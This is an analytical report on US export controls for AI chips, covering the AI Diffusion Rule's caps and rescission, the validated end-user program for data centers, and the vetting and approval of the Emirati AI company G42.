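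Most known smuggling is on the scale of what one company could order without a license under the rule. By CSIS's conversion, that limit equals about 450 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The 50 B300 servers that allegedly went from Taiwan to China through Indonesia would have held about 400 chips of the same generation, so a single company could probably have ordered them without a license. Ordering the 2,400 H100s that reportedly went through Malaysia in 2024 without a license would have taken two companies.

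For Malaysia or Indonesia, the exception would still have been stricter than the existing rules, which required no certificate and no notice to BIS. It also excluded distributors, which supply the resellers among whom Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens. But buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia already needed a license for a single H100. CSIS counts some of these countries among the possible winners. A Dubai company owned by a private individual could have bought 1,700 H100s a year with only its own certificate, in the one part of the region where licensing had probably kept smugglers away.

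The rule's text was inconsistent on whether exporters could use this exception to ship AI chips to D:1 and D:4 countries, which include Kazakhstan and the Gulf states. The section creating the exception excluded only Macau and D:5 countries, and BIS's explanation matched it. However, another section listed the exceptions available for AI chips going to those countries and left this one out. That was probably a drafting mistake, but a careful exporter would have asked BIS before shipping to Dubai.

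### Did the caps punish partners?

Malaysia had the most to lose, according to CSIS. Its data center capacity was about 100 megawatts in 2023 and on course for 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half designed for advanced Nvidia chips. Fifty thousand H100s would have used about 5 percent of the capacity designed for those chips. Malaysian companies and American cloud providers could have filled some of the rest through BIS's approval schemes, but CSIS notes that second-tier applicants would have found it harder than large American firms to meet the security requirements and would have faced questions about their Chinese suppliers.

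Malaysia also illustrated BIS's concerns. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of capacity there by 2027. A cap that left Malaysia's growth untouched would have done little about smuggling or Chinese access. It is less clear whether this justified the same cap for Portugal, which did not have similar numbers of Chinese tenants on the way.

CSIS also argues that the caps would shrink over time, because 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 22,000 of the newer B200s or 13,200 GB300s. This is a little misleading, since each of those quantities provides about the same computing power. A capped country's share of the world's computing power would shrink, though, as developers elsewhere built larger clusters. BIS intended second-tier countries to stay behind the frontier, so CSIS is really criticizing that goal. It draws a good distinction between telling a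 country it was never going to win and telling it that it may not try.

The ordinary cap was tight compared with later licenses. Firebird's 2026 license was for 41,000 GB300s in Armenia, a country of about three million people. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed 13,200 under ordinary licenses, roughly a third as many.

### Would buyers have turned to China?

Nvidia and other AI companies spoke out against the rule, according to Kharon, a firm that sells sanctions and trade research. The commercial argument was that countries unable to buy enough American chips would buy someone else's. Critics feared that competitors would fill the gap and eventually match American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

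Chinese firms had little to offer in place of Nvidia's chips in 2025. CSIS judged Huawei to be at least one or two generations behind Nvidia in chip performance and manufacturing, and did not think Chinese firms could replace Nvidia in the short term.

The longer-term risk is more convincing. CSIS expected some second-tier countries to build their own mid-level AI industries, so that they depended less on Washington, and to favour open models, whose weights the rule did not control. Since Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, this could have helped China even if Huawei sold no chips abroad. The rule lasted four months, too short to test this prediction about how governments would react over many years.

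### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes. The public comment period had two days left. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements due to start on 15 May and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

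The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two main reasons for rescinding the rule. The rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Both were familiar complaints from industry and foreign governments. Neither reason concerned diversion, and BIS did not claim that the caps would have failed to reduce it. It seems to have decided that the caps' drawbacks were too great. On the same day, it issued guidance aimed more narrowly at China's access to chips.

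The decision mattered most in countries like Thailand, where buyers would have needed a license from 15 May for anything beyond a small order. The $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly went to China as that date approached. The timing may be a coincidence, though anyone supplying Chinese buyers through Bangkok would have had good reason to ship before the deadline. The announcement removed that deadline, and Thai buyers could go on ordering as before.

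BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. Earlier that year, while working on new chip rules, Commerce denied reports that it was bringing back the old rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

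## Approval of individual data centers as validated end users

A country cap limits every buyer in the country, including honest ones. BIS could also vet a single facility and, if it passed, let sellers ship chips there without a license for each order. It opened this option to data centers in October 2024, about three months before it published the caps. The conditions were thorough, but there is no public sign that BIS ever approved a data center under them.

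### From chip plants to data centers

The validated end-user program originally served factories and engineering sites in China and India. BIS vetted a company in advance, then added its name, addresses and eligible items to the EAR. Applied Materials, an American chipmaking equipment company, won approval for Chinese sites in October 2007. Samsung and SK Hynix later had approval for almost everything their memory chip plants in China needed, except the most advanced lithography equipment.

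The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) took effect on 2 October 2024 and added a second type of approval, for data centers. An approved data center could receive AI chips, servers and most other controlled items it needed. The main exclusions were certain military goods and items that BIS controls because of missile technology or crime.

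The new approval was available in any country where AI chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. It was therefore available in the Gulf states and Central Asia but not in Thailand or India, where most buyers had nothing to gain from an approval because they didn't need a license.

The program therefore sped up an existing check without adding any new ones elsewhere. Company-1, for example, was reportedly in Bangkok, so it could buy servers without submitting an application, which would have raised awkward questions about where it planned to put them.

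### What an operator had to show

Either the operator or a company that wanted to sell to it could apply. Someone with authority to bind the operator had to sign a statement accepting the conditions, including inspections by US officials. The table lists the main requirements and the problem each one addresses.

| Requirement | Path it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Street address of each site, and a reason for needing each controlled item | A shell company with no data center, or orders larger than the site can use |
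| Details of owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and of ties to armed forces or blacklisted companies | A Chinese or military buyer behind a local company |
| Names of current and potential customers | A cloud company that acts as a front |
| Physical security and controls on staff access | Theft, or removal by employees |
| Identity checks on cloud customers, and limits on some of them | Remote use by a barred company |
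| No Chinese equipment or vendors | Suppliers who could give outsiders access to the site or network |
| Use only at the operator's own approved sites | Resale or re-export after delivery |
| Inventory reports and on-site reviews | Servers that never arrive, or later disappear |

The customer list went well beyond the usual end-user statement, and BIS excused operators from providing it only if a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented them. A front company with real premises would have had to invent customers, and officials could have checked whether they existed. The operator also had to describe how much computing power each use required, which officials could have compared with the size of the order and the electricity available at the site.

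BIS said in its explanation of the rule that operators had to keep out "prohibited" technology and vendors, but the regulation itself calls for a plan to keep out all Chinese-origin equipment and all Chinese vendors. Taken literally, this would cover cables and power supplies, many of which come from China. Even a looser reading would have been expensive for Gulf companies with Chinese suppliers.

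BIS planned to set the limits on remote users in each approval letter. Its examples included barring people who worked for companies or countries of concern, and capping the computing power an operator could provide them. It gave no figure for the cap and said it would tailor the conditions to the risk.

These limits would have let BIS restrict the renting of computing capacity, which it otherwise could not do. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR. An operator that accepted a limit in exchange for approval would still have had to comply with it.

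### The committee and the host government

The End-User Review Committee decided who got onto the list. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, according to a BIS release on the program. The committee considered the operator's compliance record, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent the diversion and misuse of computing power.

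It also considered the host country's export controls and whether its government followed the multilateral control regimes. BIS said the operator's government would need to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. An Abu Dhabi company therefore could not get approval without its government's cooperation.

This condition addresses a weakness that data center operators cannot fix, because customs officers work for the host government. The UAE's own permit rules do not require American approval for re-exports. An Emirati promise to stop unlicensed chips at the port could have filled that gap, if Washington had asked for one. BIS said that such assurances might cover a country's export controls.

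The drawback is that an honest operator could be denied approval because of its government. Kazakhstan has no customs checks on its border with Russia, so the committee would have had good reason to doubt an assurance from the Kazakh government, even if an operator in Astana guarded its servers well.

### Checks after approval

Every January and July, an approved operator had to report its inventory, when the items had arrived and who had received them. It also had to describe how it was using its computing power and name its current customers. Companies that re-exported items to the data center had to file their own reports on the quantity and value of those items.

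By comparing the two sets of reports, BIS could have caught servers that went missing on the way. If a factory in Taiwan reported sending 100 servers to Abu Dhabi and the operator reported receiving 80, BIS would have known to ask about the other 20.

Reports alone would not have been enough to catch diversion. A server that arrived in early January might not appear in a report until July, by which time it could have been moved to Shenzhen. An operator could also lie about its inventory. BIS could inspect the site, but the replicas in the Super Micro case suggest that inspectors should switch machines on and read usage logs rather than count servers. Since BIS expected only ten applications, it might have had enough staff to do this.

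An approved data center could not sell or lend its servers to anyone else without further permission, even within the same country, and could move them only between its own approved sites. Under the older program, a seller already inside the country could also supply an approved company. The stricter rule makes sense for AI servers because each additional owner makes them harder to trace.

The conditions could also lapse without any change at the data center. If BIS later stopped requiring a license for an item in the data center's country, for example because the U.S. government had come to trust that country, the operator would no longer have to follow the conditions attached to that item, including the limits on customers. BIS could still review records of earlier shipments, and sending the chips to China would still need a license.

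### Universal and national approvals

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the data center program into two authorizations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The universal authorization let a company from a first-tier country build data centers in most of the world under a single approval. The national authorization covered a company's data centers in one country and was open to companies from second-tier countries.

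Companies with universal approval had to obey the rule's percentage limits on where they put their computing power. A company that had reached the 25 percent limit for countries outside the first tier could expand there only by adding three chips in first-tier countries for each chip it added elsewhere. BIS was using the approval to influence where companies built data centers, which had little to do with the security of a given site.

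The national version had fixed ceilings that rose each year, to a maximum of 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027. Reaching that maximum would have taken about 520 megawatts of data center capacity. In February 2026, Firebird received a license for 41,000 GB300 chips, equivalent to about 155,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion. That is above the ceiling of 100,000 for the end of 2025 but below the ceiling of 270,000 for the end of 2026.

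These ceilings were much higher than the ordinary country cap, which gave companies a strong reason to accept inspection. A second-tier company that kept its records private had to compete for a share of its country's 50,000 H100s, but one vetted by BIS could have twice that many to itself in the first year.

The change also made approval depend less on the individual facility. Under the October 2024 rule, BIS approved a company to use chips at specific data centers. Under the universal version, it would have relied much more on the company to run all its sites properly. That is reasonable for a large American cloud provider, which has a reputation to protect and would quickly notice missing racks, but less so for a smaller company.

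### Did any data center receive approval?

There appears to be no public record of BIS approving an individual data center as a validated end user under any version of the program. This suggests that BIS approved none, because exporters could use the October 2024 authorization only for end users named in the EAR's published list. It is harder to know whether anyone applied, because BIS does not normally publish applications.

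BIS did prepare for approvals. In January 2025, the US export filing system added the codes C76 for universal approvals and C77 for national ones, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a Census Bureau notice to exporters. Exporters probably never had reason to use either code.

Timing probably explains most of this. The original version lasted less than four months before the Diffusion Rule rewrote it. In that time, an operator would have had to prepare a security plan, persuade its government to talk to Washington and get through a review by four departments. After BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a company had little reason to apply for an authorization that might soon disappear.

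The large approvals that followed, including those for G42, Humain and Firebird, were individual licenses. The companies have not publicly explained why they chose licenses, but the advantages are fairly clear. A single license can cover tens of thousands of chips, so becoming a validated end user would have saved little paperwork for an operator with one big order. A license applicant could also negotiate conditions for that order, whereas the validated end user program required a standing disclosure of customers and a plan to keep out Chinese suppliers. Applying to the program was not especially risky, because an operator that failed to get approval could still apply for licenses, but it took a lot of work for a small benefit.

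Companies had also seen BIS withdraw approvals under the older program. In December 2024, it removed three entities from the program in the same rule that added 140 to the Entity List (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese operations and Intel's former plant in Dalian, effective 31 December 2025. Removing them together looks more like a change of policy toward China than a response to misconduct at each plant. A data center operator in Riyadh might reasonably have worried that good behavior would not protect its approval either.

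### Removal in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule's regulatory changes and amended part 748 of the EAR, which contained the validated end-user program. The Diffusion Rule had introduced the universal and national versions of the program, so they are almost certainly gone. It is less clear whether BIS restored the October 2024 version. BIS's summary of the new rule does not mention the program, perhaps because nobody was using it.

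The new rule relies more on suppliers to check data centers. They must now get enough information about how a foreign data center screens its customers, including for Chinese ownership. If the data center will not or cannot provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a barred use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). This gives suppliers a stronger incentive to ask questions, but their sales teams are still likely to ask fewer than a committee that has access to intelligence and no financial interest in the sale.

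A data center that already provides significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 to continue. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), BIS will consider applications case by case. BIS will therefore still review individual data centers, but mainly because of their Chinese customers.

### The UAE's approved recipients

The list of approved recipients in the UAE is the program's closest successor. It is part of a change that BIS announced in July 2026 as an easing of controls. As in the data center program, BIS waives the license requirement only for named parties.

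Under the data center program, BIS judged an operator mainly on its own records and security, with the host government's assurances as one factor. With the UAE, BIS first upgraded the whole country, largely for reasons of defense and investment, and then limited the benefit for chips to recipients it had vetted. This approach depends more on relations between the U.S. and UAE governments.

BIS also controls the UAE list, whereas the data center program gave the decision to a committee that included other departments. Other agencies may well influence the list, but giving the Defense Department a formal vote would make it harder to add a recipient for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

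The committee could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of a data center's approval, and the operator had to report any significant change in its circumstances promptly. A UAE recipient that BIS drops from the list will need licenses again, like any other Emirati buyer. A listed company could also lose privileges through no fault of its own. In November, BIS warned that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule, and downgrading the UAE would greatly reduce the benefits of being listed for Emirati companies.

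## The UAE: Chinese ties, conditions and chip approvals

In January 2024, the chairman of a congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42, the UAE's leading AI company. G42 then agreed to give up Chinese suppliers and investments, took Microsoft as a shareholder and won its first large chip license. Thirty months after the request, BIS put G42 on its list of Emirati recipients that can buy AI chips without a license. American officials and their critics still disagree about how much of G42's relationship with China has ended, and whether anyone would notice if it resumed.

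### Why G42 worried Washington

G42 is an AI holding company in Abu Dhabi, founded in 2018. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Biden officials were pushing G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies, especially Huawei, and that the CIA had produced a classified report on its chief executive, Peng Xiao (summarized in Gordon 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had also raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon. According to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42*, officials feared that G42 could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government.

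A trader who resells a server through a Dubai free zone has to get it out of the country, which requires customs papers and leaves an empty rack. G42, by contrast, could keep every server in place and still help a Chinese partner by renting it computing power or sharing a model trained on the chips. Until November 2026, US rules did not clearly restrict that kind of rental. Huawei's equipment added another risk, because a supplier that maintains part of a data center may be able to access the American servers in it. If G42 broke the rules, Emirati officials would have to investigate a company that their national security adviser controls.

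Some of G42's ties to China are undisputed. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reports that Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data center equipment, and that G42 owned $100 million in shares of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. G42 also worked with BGI Genomics, a Chinese biotech firm. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, told the New York Times that the company was replacing older technology that included Chinese hardware, and that its operations fully complied with regulations.

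Xiao responded to the article at a conference in Abu Dhabi two days after it appeared. He said G42 kept American partners' data safe, but that the challenge comes once data or models reach a client, "where you don't have that type of control anymore". Counting servers cannot prevent the loss of control he described.

### The request for a review

On 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, asking her to examine whether G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. He asked for an explanation by 2 February if she decided against listing any of them.

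Citing documents the committee had reviewed, Gallagher wrote that Xiao was affiliated with a large network of Emirati and Chinese companies whose dual-use technology supported China's military. Xiao had also held senior posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati spyware developer DarkMatter. (This Pegasus is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name.) Gallagher called DarkMatter a corporate affiliate of G42 and said that Pegasus had opened a subsidiary in Beijing with Xiao as its executive director.

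In the letter, Gallagher argued that hardware and software from companies such as Microsoft and Dell could be diverted to G42's affiliates in China. He also argued that Huawei could get advanced hardware or cloud computing through partners like G42, which would not require any chips to leave Abu Dhabi. He gave no example of either happening with AI chips.

Ten of the 13 companies have a Chinese city in their names. If they were located there, BIS already required a license to send them AI chips, so adding them to the Entity List would mainly have blocked shipments of less sensitive goods. Listing G42 itself would have mattered far more, because it would have cut off the UAE's main AI company from nearly all American technology.

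Some of the links in the letter are also weak. One connects G42 to the head of a Beijing research institute, partly because he had lectured at the same conferences as the president of an Abu Dhabi university where Xiao held a leadership post. The evidence of ties to Huawei and BGI is much stronger, since G42 did business with both.

G42 replied on 11 January that it "categorically denies" the claims about its links to the Chinese government and military industry. According to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024), the company said that partnerships with Chinese firms were normal for a global technology company. It also said its strategy since 2022 had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies on advanced technology. This seems inconsistent with what Xiao told the Financial Times a month earlier, when he described giving up Huawei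 hardware as a choice that G42 now had to make. Both statements could be true if the company stopped signing new Chinese deals in 2022 but kept equipment it already had.

BIS does not appear to have put G42 on the Entity List. The threat of a listing may still have helped, because a company that depends on American chips has good reason to avoid one.

### The missile software report

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had gone to Huawei and helped extend the range of China's PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* summarizes the report, whose sources said the technology included software that optimizes a missile's flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken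 any law.

The allegation comes from unnamed people describing intelligence that isn't public. Middle East Eye's account includes no response from G42, whose general denial in 2024 came before the report. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, calls the transfer unconfirmed but recommends an intelligence review and says the administration should consider suspending further technology transfers to the UAE.

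The report concerns software, so it is not evidence that G42 diverted chips. It is relevant because it describes G42 giving a Chinese partner something useful and then losing control over where it went, much as Xiao had described for clients. If the account is accurate, the officials who later approved Microsoft's investment and the first chip licenses had probably known about it for years. They may have thought the conditions they were negotiating would prevent a repeat, but they have not said so publicly.

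### What G42 agreed to give up

G42 reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China, Bloomberg later reported. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) mentions that understanding and adds that G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure as part of the Microsoft deal. In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out its purchases from Huawei, saying, "We cannot work with both sides."

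He also had a commercial reason. Chinese AI companies were "not leaders in this domain", he said, while G42 was already working with Microsoft, OpenAI and Cerebras. Giving up Huawei for Nvidia was therefore probably a good deal for G42 even without American pressure.

G42 sold a Chinese investment in February 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Gallagher said he was glad to see the company reduce its exposure. In April, Bloomberg reported that G42 was selling its Chinese stakes in return for assured access to Nvidia chips and other American technology. Selling shares in ByteDance removes a financial interest but has little effect on whether Chinese engineers can use a server in Abu Dhabi. Removing Huawei equipment does more for security if someone independent confirms the removal, but neither the American nor the Emirati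 government seems to have published such a check.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

Microsoft (2024) announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* that Tarun Chhabra, a Biden White House adviser, later called the investment a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei.

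The deal came with a binding contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the parties are Microsoft and G42, and the two governments were consulted without signing it. In November 2025, Microsoft said that the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards in four areas:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
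- data protection and responsible use of AI
- checks on customers' identities

The requirement to check customers could address the rental problem if the companies screen for Chinese ownership as well as names on a blacklist. Microsoft says it discussed drafts with members of both parties in Congress and changed the agreement in response, and that it has built a compliance system based on industry auditing standards. These descriptions don't cover who audits G42, how often, or what happens after a violation, so the public can't judge from them how strict the agreement is.

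Microsoft is a large shareholder in G42 with a seat on its board, so it can learn much more about the company than a US export control officer could. It would also lose money if Washington cut G42 off, which gives it a reason both to prevent violations and to keep quiet about minor ones. The US government presumably can't enforce the contract directly because it is not a party to it. Its main leverage is its power to refuse chip licenses.

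### How many chips Washington approved

Washington let Microsoft import chips into the UAE well before it let G42 do so. The Biden administration licensed Microsoft to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, as GB300s. These figures come from Microsoft, which has little reason to misstate licenses that BIS can look up.

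An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's TPP. If Microsoft calculated its equivalents by TPP, the second group of licenses covered only about 5,000 GB300s, and all its licenses together covered the equivalent of about 26,000 H100s.

The US and the UAE announced a framework in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. According to Middle East Eye, it envisioned the UAE buying up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, of which American companies operating in the UAE would manage 400,000 and G42 would receive 100,000. Even if all 500,000 had been H100s, one year's purchases would have been ten times what the UAE could have bought in three years with ordinary licenses under the Diffusion Rule, which BIS dropped that same week.

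The two governments also agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. A full year's allowance of 500,000 GB300s would need about 1.3 gigawatts, at about 2.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. That would not fit in the first phase, although American companies have other sites in the country. The framework set a ceiling for future licenses, and approvals came slowly.

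G42 was the last to get US approval for chips. In October 2025, news outlets reported that Washington had approved billions of dollars' worth of AI chip exports to the UAE, but Bloomberg said the first license included none for G42. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that US officials wanted to cut off G42's direct access altogether. In November, however, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for the company, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

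| Approval | Recipient | Amount | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration licenses | Microsoft | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 6,800 |
| September 2025 licenses | Microsoft | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 |
| November 2025 license | G42 | Up to 35,000 chips | 130,000, if all are GB300s |
| July 2026 rule | G42, Core42, eight US companies, UAE government agencies | No stated limit | No stated limit |

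The November license looks much smaller than it was beside Microsoft's numbers, because Microsoft counted in A100s. If G42 ordered GB300s, its license covered about five times as much computing power as all the licenses Microsoft had disclosed, but only about a third of G42's share for one year under the framework. G42 would need roughly 88 megawatts to run the chips, which a large data center in Abu Dhabi could supply, so the size of the order is not suspicious in the way Company-1's was in Bangkok.

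### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS removed most of the need for these licenses through a final rule, which the law allowed it to issue without asking for public comments. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, has three main parts.

BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which placed it in a tier with Japan and South Korea (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). Exporters still need a license for items that required one because of their type, but they can now use more license exceptions. The most valuable is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many military and dual-use goods. In the UAE, only recipients that BIS has approved for STA can receive goods under it.

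BIS also kept the license requirement for AI chips. This took special wording, because A:5 countries were otherwise exempt. For weaker chips, BIS rewrote the regulation to name the UAE. For the most powerful chips, it relied on the worldwide license requirement left over from the Diffusion Rule and announced that it would keep enforcing that requirement in the UAE but not in other A:5 countries.

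The third part is the list of approved recipients. A sale needs no license if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on it.

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for AI chips? | Approved for STA? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Yes |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud) and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | Yes |
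| MGX, an Emirati investment firm | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and all other companies | Yes | No |

The American companies' approval extends to all their subsidiaries, while the entry for G42 covers only the companies named in it. Presight AI, a G42 subsidiary on Gallagher's list, would apparently still need a license to receive a server of its own, though it would not need one to use Core42's servers remotely.

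A trader in a free zone can probably also handle a server on its way to G42, because BIS requires approval only for the final recipient and the end users. BIS says so explicitly for sales under STA, and the wording for chips suggests the same. The trader would break the rules if it sold the server to someone else, but BIS would have reviewed neither the trader nor the order.

BIS left the address column blank for both G42 and Core42. It said in a note that approved companies can receive items at any of their addresses in the UAE, although the note refers to STA, which neither company can use. The validated end-user program, by contrast, tied servers to named sites. An inspector will have to ask G42 or the sellers where G42's chips should be.

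Approval does not override the rules on prohibited uses and users (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). For example, selling to G42 would still need a license if the seller knew that the servers were going to a Chinese military user. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that "knowing" includes being aware that this is highly probable. The rules put the burden of checking on sellers, who have limited reason to look closely at a customer that BIS has approved.

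The entries for G42 and Core42 also contain no conditions, so chips that arrive without a license aren't automatically subject to the terms attached to the November 2025 approval. G42 may have accepted equivalent terms in an agreement that neither government has published. If it hasn't, BIS gave up licensing, its easiest way of imposing them, when it removed the limit on how many chips G42 could buy.

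BIS estimated that the rule would reduce license applications by about 50 a year and save exporters $950 in paperwork. Even 50 applications could cover many chips, since one application had covered up to 35,000.

### The deadline to become American

BIS gave G42 and Core42 nine months, until 6 April 2027, to become U.S. companies. In its explanation of the rule, it said that if they miss the deadline, they will have to apply to keep their approval. It did not define "become U.S. companies." EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter that covers the region, reported in November 2026 that export control specialists had never seen such a requirement and did not know how a company could meet it.

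G42 could incorporate in Delaware, sell a majority stake to Americans, or put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. Incorporation alone would change little, because Sheikh Tahnoon would still control the company. A majority sale would put American owners in charge, and US courts could order them to hand over records.

Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become an American company, mostly owned by US investors, people familiar with the discussions told The Wall Street Journal (*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, reprinted by Hindustan Times). Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all requirements.

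The regulation is stricter than the explanation in one respect. Under a note to the list, the approval of both companies "shall automatically expire" on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for companies that have become American. So even if G42 had American owners, it would need BIS to act before the deadline, perhaps by moving it to the list of US companies. That move might also cover its subsidiaries, which would give the group wider access than it has now.

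If G42 has to apply, it will use the same process as any other company that wants to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. That is a short time to investigate a company with G42's history, though BIS should already know a good deal about it.

G42 sells "sovereign AI", computing that governments in the Middle East and Africa can use without giving up legal control of their data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this pitch, because US law can require American companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

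### The case for approval

Supporters of the approvals make three main arguments, about security, the alliance and competition with China.

Their security argument has become stronger since 2023. G42 says it has given up Chinese suppliers, has an American shareholder on its board and is bound by the assurance agreement. Smith told Reuters in November 2025 that G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needed to comply with US law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. Smith sits on G42's board, so he is well placed to know but not independent.

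In February 2026, G42 announced plans to build a system to secure and monitor American AI chips. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that the system would include cryptographic tracking and end-user checks, and could give American officials "total transparency" about who was using G42's clusters (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

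Cryptographic tracking usually relies on a secret key stored inside each chip. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and only the genuine chip can use its key to produce the right reply. This would defeat the hair-dryer trick in the Super Micro case, because a replica server with a copied label has no key. It would not show who was renting the chip, so the checks on customers matter more for G42. The system could be better than anything BIS requires of an ordinary buyer, but when Helberg praised it, G42 had announced only an intention, and he described it as voluntary.

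The UAE's alliance with the United States has also grown closer. BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its role in the war against Iran. According to The Wall Street Journal, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, Emirati officials asked the White House to upgrade their country's trade status, pointing to India, whose status improved after it became a Major Defense Partner. The UAE took a risk by fighting alongside the United States, and because it depends on American protection, it has more to lose by helping China get chips.

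The argument based on competition with China is that the UAE will buy AI technology elsewhere if the United States refuses to sell it. In 2024, Chhabra said that Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries with a strong American military or economic presence. Microsoft and Nvidia, like critics of the Diffusion Rule, have argued that refusing to sell chips to partners would push them toward Chinese suppliers. In the UAE, that threat was weak for AI chips but more realistic for servers, networks and cloud services, since G42 had already bought Huawei equipment for its data centers. The approvals gave G42 a reason to replace that equipment.

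Most of the chips planned under the framework would also go to American companies. The risk from G42 therefore applies to about a fifth of the planned total, which is still 100,000 chips a year.

### What critics object to

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran, but that this did not necessarily show it could keep a data center secure. This seems right, because shooting down Iranian missiles is evidence of the UAE's loyalty in a war with Iran but not much evidence of whether G42 would refuse a profitable Chinese customer.

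Critics also say that the Chinese ties have not ended. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports concern that G42 could rent computing power to Beijing. There is no public evidence that G42 has rented restricted chips to Chinese companies, and the assurance agreement may forbid it. But Helberg's defense suggests that the issue is unresolved. He told Congress that the UAE has worked to address Washington's concerns about "various transactions involving China", which shows that the Emirati government cooperates but also that some transactions still concerned Washington. He added that the same worries apply to most American partners, including Canada.

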